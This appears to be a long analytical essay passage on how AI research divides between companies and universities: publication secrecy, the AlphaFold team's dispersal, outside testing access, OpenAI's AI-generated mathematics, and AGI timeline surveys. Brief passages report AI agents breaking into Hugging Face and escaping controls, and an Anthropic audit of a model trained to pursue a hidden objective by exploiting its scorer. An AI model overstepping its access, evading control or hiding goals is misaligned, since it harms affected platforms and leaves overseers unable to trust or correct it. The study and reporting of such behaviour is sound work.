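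Gaps in the data probably make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is. Companies leave some results unpublished, and Klinger and colleagues expect these to be mostly applied findings that would have made the collection less diverse. The matching also misses many little-known universities, some of which may pursue unfashionable ideas. It also misses small start-ups with radical ideas, but they publish little. Since the data end before ChatGPT, they are better evidence about how the division developed than about its present size.

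The same pattern appears within individual careers. Roman Jurowetzki and co-authors tracked AI researchers and found that their work became less novel after they moved to industry. A company may withhold its most original work from publication, and a manager who wants a working product may prefer less novel work, so the change doesn't necessarily mean the researchers had run out of ideas.

Patents are a rougher measure of how close each group works to the market. According to 爱范儿, companies' share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% in the two decades to 2019, even as their share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points. Over the same period, their share of patents rose from 86% to 95%. More patents suggest more late-stage work, although companies also patent findings that a university would have published without a patent.

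### Theory from companies, engineering from universities

Companies do basic research as well as applied work. Like the transformer, the best-known scaling laws came from a company. These formulas relate a language model's errors to its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. OpenAI researchers published them in 2020 after finding that errors fell smoothly and predictably as these quantities grew. The paper's first author, Jared Kaplan, was also a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University.

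A scaling law has obvious value to a company about to spend millions of dollars on one training run, even though it resembles the work of a physics department. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used scaling measurements to argue that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They then trained a model with a quarter as many parameters as one of their earlier models, using about the same compute, and it performed better.

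University researchers also do a lot of engineering. In 2022 a group led from Stanford published FlashAttention, which makes transformers run faster by reducing how often a graphics processor moves data in and out of its main memory. Companies soon adopted it. The following year another Stanford group built a chatbot called Alpaca for under $600 by further training a language model released by Meta on examples generated with an OpenAI model. The group wanted to give academics something like ChatGPT to study.

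These cases fit Aghion and colleagues' account better than the common picture, because they define basic research by its distance from a sale rather than by how abstract it is. Scaling laws are abstract but close to a purchasing decision. The group that built Alpaca had no product to sell, though its work was practical. Meta had also paid to train the underlying model, so in terms of the example, the group's c was very small.

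FlashAttention fits the model less well. It was immediately useful to companies with large computing bills, so the model implies that a company should have developed it, but academics did. Academics like solving practical problems too, especially when the solution brings them recognition.

### What happened to the AlphaFold team

Google DeepMind's reassignment of its AlphaFold researchers shows how a company can change which questions its scientists study. DeepMind began work on AlphaFold, its protein program, in 2018. By July 2026, almost a quarter of the original papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

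Some of those who stayed at DeepMind moved to projects built on Gemini, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Another group joined Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Alphabet created out of DeepMind. Much of this work still addresses scientific questions, so some researchers could continue doing science instead of moving to products. Jonas Adler, however, joined John Jumper on the coding team for part of the year.

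Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, denied that Google had changed direction, according to 爱范儿's paraphrase. Yet The Decoder quotes him as telling the Financial Times that DeepMind had spent nine years on "grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project, and that "the strategy has evolved." DeepMind also said the moves reflected evolving scientific priorities, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). The statements are compatible if Kohli meant that DeepMind still studies proteins and genomes but no longer builds a team around each problem. Many of its scientists are now developing Gemini-based systems meant to help with research generally.

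The breakup of DeepMind's AlphaFold team gave biologists less reason for alarm than the headlines suggested. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that many of the staff moves happened more than a year earlier and that the public database and prediction service are still running. Researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of the work. John Moult, who co-founded the contest in which AlphaFold proved itself in 2020, was not surprised that DeepMind had moved on. The company had picked a problem with a clear measure of success and had succeeded. Moult added that many related problems remain unsolved, such as predicting the different shapes that one protein takes as it works.

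A university laboratory that had spent eight years on proteins would probably have moved on to those problems, since its staff would have had the expertise and the freedom to choose them. DeepMind's managers could instead assign their protein experts to improve Gemini's coding. Still, AlphaFold does not easily fit a simple reading of the model, because a company paid for years of research that was not close to yielding a product. Perhaps Alphabet valued the prestige, hoped to start a drug business, or was content for a time to let DeepMind behave like a university. None of these reasons would have obliged Alphabet to continue the research when its priorities changed.

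A few days after the report, in August, Demis Hassabis gave up his post as DeepMind's chief executive to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Google's chief executive. Three unnamed engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) thought DeepMind was losing its independence. Google disputed that power was shifting to its headquarters and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. The engineers also blamed delays to a new Gemini model on the company's failure to give coding enough priority, so they were partly complaining that DeepMind had been too slow to direct people toward a commercial need.

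Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop with several colleagues. The new company is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Dean said it might make decisions against its purely financial interests, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google is an investor and will supply its cloud computing. Dean's choice suggests that he also doubted whether a large public company could promise scientists lasting freedom, though a new company with investors may struggle to keep that promise too.

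### Whether separation keeps more approaches alive

Economists who defend separation argue that two sets of rewards lead researchers to a wider range of projects than one would. Their favourite example is neural networks, the kind of program behind AlexNet and the transformer. Researchers worked out many of the key ideas in the 1950s and 1980s, but the hardware and data to use them on a large scale arrived only in the 2010s. Few companies would have paid for research that took so long to become useful. Joshua Tenenbaum, who studies human and machine intelligence at MIT, has said he hopes his own students' work will succeed in the same way, though it might take another couple of decades. Universities don't deserve all the credit, however, because Bell Labs also helped to keep neural network research going.

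Keeping several approaches in use is partly insurance. Deep-learning systems can fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, or when malicious users try to fool them. If a serious flaw can't be fixed, researchers will need an alternative that others have kept in working order. Approaches can also be combined. AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining deep learning with tree search, an older method of looking ahead through possible moves. The company could combine the two methods only because both already existed.

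No single company would get most of the benefit of this insurance, so companies are likely to provide too little of it. Academics may too. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology, even though society would be better off if some of them kept working on an alternative. Academics who want citations have similar incentives, because more people will read and cite a paper on a popular method.

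Academic freedom does not guarantee variety in Aghion and colleagues' model either. They assume that all scientists at a given stage share the same taste, so they all follow the practical strategy or all leave it for the alternative. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but some research does appeal to nearly everyone in a field. They end by asking whether rewards based on citations encourage fads. Different employers will support different approaches only if academics' interests differ from those of companies, and preferably from one another's.

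The data only partly support the case for separation. Klinger and colleagues found that academic research was more diverse than company research, as defenders of separation would expect. But diversity across the whole field had stagnated, and companies can't have caused this by themselves, because universities write most AI papers. Academics may have followed companies, whose research was more influential, or they may have chosen deep learning because it worked. Klinger and colleagues suggest that smaller universities may do more to preserve diversity.

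Stagnation is also less worrying in a field that is growing quickly. About 60% of the AI papers in the collection date from after 2018. If topics kept roughly the same shares during that growth, many minority approaches gained researchers without becoming more prominent. Symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, shrank as a share of the field, but it could still have many researchers because the field is so much larger.

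To see what would happen if universities and companies were more or less separate, researchers have to study a change in the relationship between them, because comparing averages for the two can't show this. Economists found a better test in mouse genetics, where the chemical company DuPont held patents covering certain genetically engineered mice. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated easier terms for academics who wanted to use them. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, set out how public and private researchers should respond when important research materials become more open. In a related study, most of the same economists found that after the terms were eased, academics did more research with the mice and took it in more varied directions. The easier terms let academics use the mice for work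 that DuPont had not planned, but didn't make DuPont more or less separate from the universities.

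## What companies publish, withhold and let outsiders test

AI companies control access to their models, and to what their own researchers discover, much as DuPont controlled access to its mice.

Suppose a researcher at a frontier laboratory finds that a change in training makes a model better at long tasks but more likely to hide its mistakes. Her employer may patent the change, use it in a product, mention the fault in the safety document released with the model, let her write a paper, or do none of these things.

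### Where a finding can go

Outsiders learn most from a paper, which can describe the method and the fault in enough detail for others to repeat the work. University researchers decide whether to submit their own papers, but at a company, managers and internal reviewers decide first, so conference reviewers see only the papers the company has approved.

Companies choose whether to apply for a patent. An application has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to use it, and patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing. Google both patented the transformer and published it in a paper. An application for a new training method would describe the method, but the company's lawyers would have no reason to add that a model trained with it hides its mistakes.

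A company reports its safety tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Readers might learn from it how often the model hid its mistakes, but probably not enough about the model's training to trace the cause. The company chooses most of the tests and often decides when to publish the results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a similar document, about three weeks later.

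If executives put the model into a product, customers may run into the fault without knowing what causes it. Outsiders can't run into it at all if the company uses the model only for its own work.

A company can leave a finding unpublished without deciding to withhold it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that independent researchers later found more incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. Outsiders cannot count the findings that companies leave unreported. Researchers who move to industry publish about 65% fewer papers, but that drop includes work that nobody meant to publish.

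### How the rules tightened

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

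Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It does publish much of its safety research.

Google DeepMind kept its academic habits longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind delayed publication of generative AI papers it considered strategically sensitive by six months. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit.

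DeepMind also held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to former employees cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The restriction on work about OpenAI's models can't have been absolute, because in 2023 DeepMind researchers and academics published a way to make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data, after giving OpenAI 90 days to respond.

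DeepMind may have lost staff because of the rules. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepMind had begun losing more staff to rivals at about the time it tightened the rules, and that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic. But Anthropic restricts publication too, so a wish to publish probably doesn't explain why they went there.

OpenAI has moved toward disclosing how much its agents contribute to its own AI research. In September 2026 it published early measurements of that contribution and said that the law should require companies to report such progress.

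### Who builds on company papers

When a company stops publishing, the loss to the field depends on how much other researchers were using its papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured this for company-funded papers. They analysed nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified the funders from the acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, public and non-profit bodies funded 51%, and the rest named no funder.

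The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for publicly funded papers and 10 for unfunded ones. The references in company-funded papers were 4.79 years old on average, only about seven weeks newer than those in publicly funded papers.

Gnewuch and Ruas measured insularity by taking the share of company-funded papers' citations that went to other company-funded papers, then subtracting the average share of citations that all three funding groups gave to company-funded papers. The result was two percentage points. Company-funded papers would get this score if they gave 20% of their citations to one another and the other two groups each gave 17% of theirs to company-funded papers, because the three shares average 18%.

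That mild preference doesn't support the paper's claim that company-funded research is more insular, because publicly funded and unfunded papers both favour their own kind more strongly by the same measure.

Another headline result, that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact compared with 4% of publicly funded ones, exaggerates the difference. Gnewuch and Ruas divided each group's h5-index by its number of papers. The index is the largest number h for which h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. Company-funded papers therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while publicly funded papers needed 893. They also treat a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations as explaining 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%.

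None of this shows that company money makes a paper more influential. Companies may fund groups that were already successful, and 58% of the papers they funded were about language or computer vision, two very active subjects. Some highly cited papers introduce widely used tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Employees also have little reason to name their employer as a funder, so many papers written inside companies probably count as unfunded. NeurIPS is missing because the database didn't cover it.

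The share of company-funded papers fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, while other researchers cited such papers more. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were publishing more on their own websites and in other outlets without peer review. Cost-cutting is another possible reason.

### Four levels of access

Outsiders can also learn about a model by testing it, and what they can find out depends on how much of it they can access.

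| Access | What a tester can do | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text interface | Send prompts and read the replies | Will the model give dangerous instructions if a user disguises the request? |
| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing a reply | Look for patterns that accompany a topic or behaviour | Does the model recognise that it is taking a test, even if it doesn't mention this? |
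| Weights, another name for the model's parameters | Retrain the model or disable parts of it | How easily could a thief remove the safeguards? |
| Training data | Search the data for likely sources of a reply | Did the model work out an answer or copy it? |

A tester with only a text interface can show that a model does something dangerous, but can't show that it never would, because an untried prompt might trigger it. The company can also change the model between tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly discussed testing each other's models with this level of access, under a plan that covers only models already on sale (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*).

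A 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers shows why deeper access matters. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and four teams tried to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that had only a text interface failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and because the team that failed had neither the weights nor the data, the comparison can't separate the value of one from the other.

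Some companies, including Meta and Alibaba, have released the weights of many models, but seldom the training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their best models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score was 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, though some of the fall may be due to changes in the index's questions and the companies it covered. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The index measures disclosure, so a company can score highly even if its model is unsafe.

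Even independent testers may have to keep secrets for a company. In 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had paid for the work, and an agreement barred Epoch AI from disclosing this until OpenAI announced a record score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI also had many of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI withheld some problems for its own tests and later said it should have pushed harder for openness.

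### Protection for testers

Researchers who test a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 100 AI researchers asked companies for a legal and technical "safe harbour", according to Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report. A company would promise not to sue people (the legal part) or suspend their accounts (the technical part) for testing its models, provided they act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults.

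Companies have trouble telling researchers from people who want dangerous instructions, since both may send the same prompts. Some of the organisers proposed that universities or other independent bodies vet the researchers, so that companies don't choose who tests them.

A law could protect them instead, but researchers failed in October 2024 to get an exemption from US copyright law. It would have let them bypass technical locks when testing AI models for bias and similar faults. The US Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, largely because the obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from the ban on breaking locks. A company's promise would therefore help testers more than the exemption would have, though neither would give them access to a model that the company hasn't released.

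### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. They cover 372 groups of related results, many on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

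Anyone can read OpenAI's manuscripts, and mathematicians began finding errors almost immediately. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

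About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about those without a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

A successful Lean check doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models may have found two different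 proofs.

Outsiders know much less about the system that produced the manuscripts. OpenAI summarised the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results and didn't publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

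He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The figure of about 9% from dividing 372 by 4,000 isn't a success rate, because one group can contain several results and OpenAI chose which results to release. How the model behaved on the other problems may matter more for safety than its successes. People could trust it more if it reported that it had failed than if it wrote thousands of convincing false proofs.

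Other questions can't be settled without the training data. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had been working together on Navier–Stokes and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. According to his statement, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI denies using the pair's ideas. Access to the finished model might reveal signs of copying, but searching its training data would provide more direct evidence.

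OpenAI took advice on the release. It had asked several mathematicians to join an external advisory board, but they set up an unpaid, independent group instead, according to *Ведущие математики создали независимую группу для работы с ИИ-компаниями* (2026). The group can't make decisions for OpenAI. It asked for all the prompts and said it disapproved of companies testing closed models on hard mathematical problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. Its members feared a two-tier system in which companies leave other mathematicians behind. OpenAI followed some of the group's advice on presentation but ignored its main objection.

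Meta had been less secretive a few days earlier. It said that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Other people can at least try similar prompts on that model. But Meta claimed far fewer results, and OpenAI might reasonably want more time to test a more capable model before releasing it.

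### What secrecy protects

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. An information hazard is a true finding whose publication could help someone cause harm, such as a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a dangerous virus. Publishing the prompt would help attackers much more than publishing how often such prompts succeed. Once the company has fixed the fault, it can often publish the prompt too. Allowing time for a fix before publishing is common practice in computer security, and the DeepMind researchers followed it when they gave OpenAI 90 days' notice about ChatGPT's training data.

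The case for protecting weights is stronger. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company couldn't get them back. This risk justifies strict limits on who can hold the weights and on what the company publishes about how it guards them. A company can still give outside testers access on its own machines, and the leading companies have recently promised to let some evaluators work inside the company.

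Companies also need to stop rivals from copying expensive research, such as training methods, model designs and data selection, or they will fund less of it. Secrecy may also serve safety if it keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading, which is close to Anthropic's stated reason for not publishing such work. But it prevents outsiders from checking the methods, and a company can cite safety to justify a commercial decision. OpenAI cited both competition and safety for leaving details out of the GPT-4 report, so readers couldn't tell which reason applied to which detail.

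None of these arguments justifies hiding that a model performed worse than a competitor's, as DeepMind reportedly did. Publishing such a result would help customers and safety researchers a good deal and rivals very little. The arguments also don't justify concealing that an agent escaped its controls, although a company may need to delay describing exactly how it did so.

In the mathematics case, the arguments for secrecy apply to the model's weights and perhaps its training methods, but hardly to the list of problems the model failed to solve. Prompts can reveal how a company organises its agents, but if a single prompt to a single agent was usually enough, OpenAI has little to protect by withholding them.

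OpenAI's next mathematical announcement showed that secrecy can achieve little once part of a result is public. On October 26 it claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It gave the 1,147-page proof to five outside physicists. On November 10 the physicists accepted the result and released about a million lines of Lean code but not the written proof, which they said they didn't fully understand, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to reconstruct a written version from the code, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog.

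The post also argues that OpenAI proved a weaker kind of existence than the official problem requires. Outsiders can check this claim because the code is public. The physicists judged that the proof does meet the first part of the problem.

Academics may respond to company secrecy by becoming secretive themselves. *Getting Access*, a later post on the same blog, describes a physics workshop where some panels were open only to academics. Many participants reportedly feared that people connected to the laboratories would take their ideas and develop them with models and computing power that the academics didn't have. The account is second-hand, but Buckmaster's experience makes the fear understandable.

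## When AGI is expected, and how the expected date shapes research

Employees of a frontier laboratory see what a new model can do before anyone else. OpenAI, for example, spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it. This early access may be one reason people at these companies tend to expect AGI sooner than academics do, although the evidence for a general difference between companies and universities is weaker than it first looks.

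The expected date of AGI affects which research is worth starting. A project meant to make AGI safer helps only if it finishes in time. In forecasting, a timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over possible dates. Forecasters usually summarise it by its median, the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 50%.

### Definitions decades apart

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but it doesn't specify how much work counts as "most". Survey organisers need a more exact definition, and they have chosen different ones.

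AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In its latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the survey. When asked about automating every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

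The 56-year gap is hard to explain, because an occupation looks like a set of tasks. AI Impacts' own researchers aren't sure why it is so large. Perhaps a job involves more than the tasks anyone would list for it. Or many respondents may have no settled date in mind and answer according to what the question makes them picture, such as a computer writing code or a robot replacing a surgeon.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

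The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, also gave an 80% chance of agreement, but their median date was 2047.

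The panel's estimates imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% multiplied by 50%), not 50%. If the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it would reach 50% in about 2057.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much narrower milestone that it calls the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a member who used to work at OpenAI, gave mid-2028 as his median estimate for reaching it.

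| Milestone | Whose forecast | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| A company would give up its human software engineers before its AI | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| A system on sale outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
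| Machines can take over every occupation | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

Different definitions explain only part of this spread. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would meet most of LEAP's definition, and they would also have to handle physical work. Yet the date for this harder milestone is eight years earlier than LEAP's. The two surveys asked different people, and LEAP's question also requires a majority of experts to agree that AGI has arrived, which could take years.

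Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate three events that forecasters often treat as one. First, an AGI system exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, people use it widely, and later still, it has a measurable effect on the economy. American factories became more productive only two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster, but the delay could still be long enough for both a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 to be right.

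Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of this RAND report, which the human researchers then checked. The report still uses "high-level machine intelligence" both for machines that beat people at every task and for machines that meet the much lower standard of matching a typical worker in most professions.

### Whether current methods are enough

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The reasoning is that AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, so a model that programs very well can already do much of it. If such models help build better ones, which then do the same, progress could speed up until people are no longer needed. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in the 1960s, and researchers now call it an intelligence explosion.

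For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the automation of AI research. Seventeen described roughly the same sequence, in which AI tools first make human researchers faster, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole projects by themselves.

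Speeding up one part of research speeds up the whole project by less. Suppose a researcher spends half her time programming and the other half waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Eleven of the 25 interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably tell beforehand which idea will transform the field, so it is hard to train a model to recognise such an idea.

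Other researchers think current methods will not produce AGI, however much companies spend on them. Yann LeCun, who built up Meta's AI research, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because predicting text teaches them too little about the physical world. Fortune reported in March 2025 that most academics seemed to agree with him, citing a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. More than three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

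AAAI surveyed 475 people to accompany a study that 24 experienced researchers carried out from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 60 per cent of respondents expected human-like reasoning to require methods that are at least half symbolic, or rule-based. It also reports that the 24 researchers thought systems at the time planned badly over long periods, could not keep learning after training and had no structured memory of past events. The criticism about planning has weakened the most, because models have since become much better at long programming tasks.

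The survey question was about scaling alone, so it was narrower than the headlines about it. By 2025, companies were already doing more than scaling, for instance by training models to reason at length before answering. A respondent could therefore doubt that scaling alone would produce AGI and still expect a company to build it fairly soon.

Some researchers apparently expect AGI soon even though they think it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, for a total of 66% after rounding. But 52% said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have given both answers. The sample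 is small and comes from a media outlet, but it shows that needing a breakthrough and expecting a long wait are separate beliefs. Someone may expect human or automated researchers to make the breakthrough soon.

### Inside and outside the frontier laboratories

The interviews by Field and colleagues are the best evidence of a split between company and university researchers. Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at a frontier laboratory, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Most of the frontier laboratory researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics held a wider range of views, and more of them saw major obstacles that would require new ideas.

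There were exceptions to this split. One professor said he saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, because much of it is searching through possible settings for a model. A company researcher rejected the idea of a sudden take-off and expected gradual change.

People at the companies attributed the difference to experience. A former company researcher said insiders remember the objections people raised two and four years earlier, which turned out to be wrong. Every interviewee at a frontier laboratory reported regular discussions of AI that improves itself, often with their managers' encouragement. Some academics had hardly considered it. One doctoral student said colleagues might think anyone who raised the subject was a crackpot, and a professor described criticism as a way of showing competence: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough."

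Sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors and gain from exaggerating what their models will do. Interviewees at the companies also said that people who believe AGI is near are more likely to leave a university for a frontier laboratory. These moves can widen the split in expectations even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if 20 of 100 academics expect AGI soon and ten of those 20 join companies, the share at the university falls from 20% to 11%, while the companies gain ten researchers who all expect AGI soon.

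The four former employees provide weak evidence about which explanation matters more. They had seen the technology from the inside, but their views were mixed, so inside knowledge does not seem to lead everyone who has it to the same conclusion. However, doubters may be more likely to leave, and four people are too few to establish much.

Field and colleagues' recruitment method limits what their study can show. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven were found by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through professional contacts and interviewees' recommendations. The academics had therefore probably thought about automated research more than most of their colleagues, so the interviews may understate the split. On the other hand, recommendations can lead to people who think alike. Claude, a language model,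 sorted the interviewees into categories for the comparison between employers. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody measured whether a second person would have found the same ones.

Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. They report in their summary that 17 of the 25 respondents expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. But in the detailed results, only ten of the 20 people who answered clearly expected companies to keep the models internal, while four expected public release and six gave conditional answers. The 17 may include people who expected companies to hold back some models or sell weaker versions.

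The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would also help competitors. People in ten interviews mentioned that customers and researchers compete for the same chips, as they do at Google. One interviewee guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. People in ten interviews argued the opposite, that companies must release their best products to bring in revenue and investment. If companies do keep these models internal, outsiders will learn late that the technology exists. LEAP's definition would add to the delay because it includes only systems on sale.

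### What the larger surveys show

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that forecasts do not generally differ by profession. It reports the first three rounds of forecasts from 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. The differences between these groups were small and rarely statistically significant.

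The experts still disagreed a great deal. About half the variation in their forecasts came from differences between individuals, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. When Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. We can infer little about an expert's answer from the fact that they work in industry.

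A smaller survey had similar results. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people, mostly academics, to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Academics averaged 3.18 on the claim that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and industry professionals averaged 2.93. On the claim that existing methods can produce AGI, academics averaged 2.40 and industry professionals 2.29, so the industry group was, if anything, slightly more sceptical.

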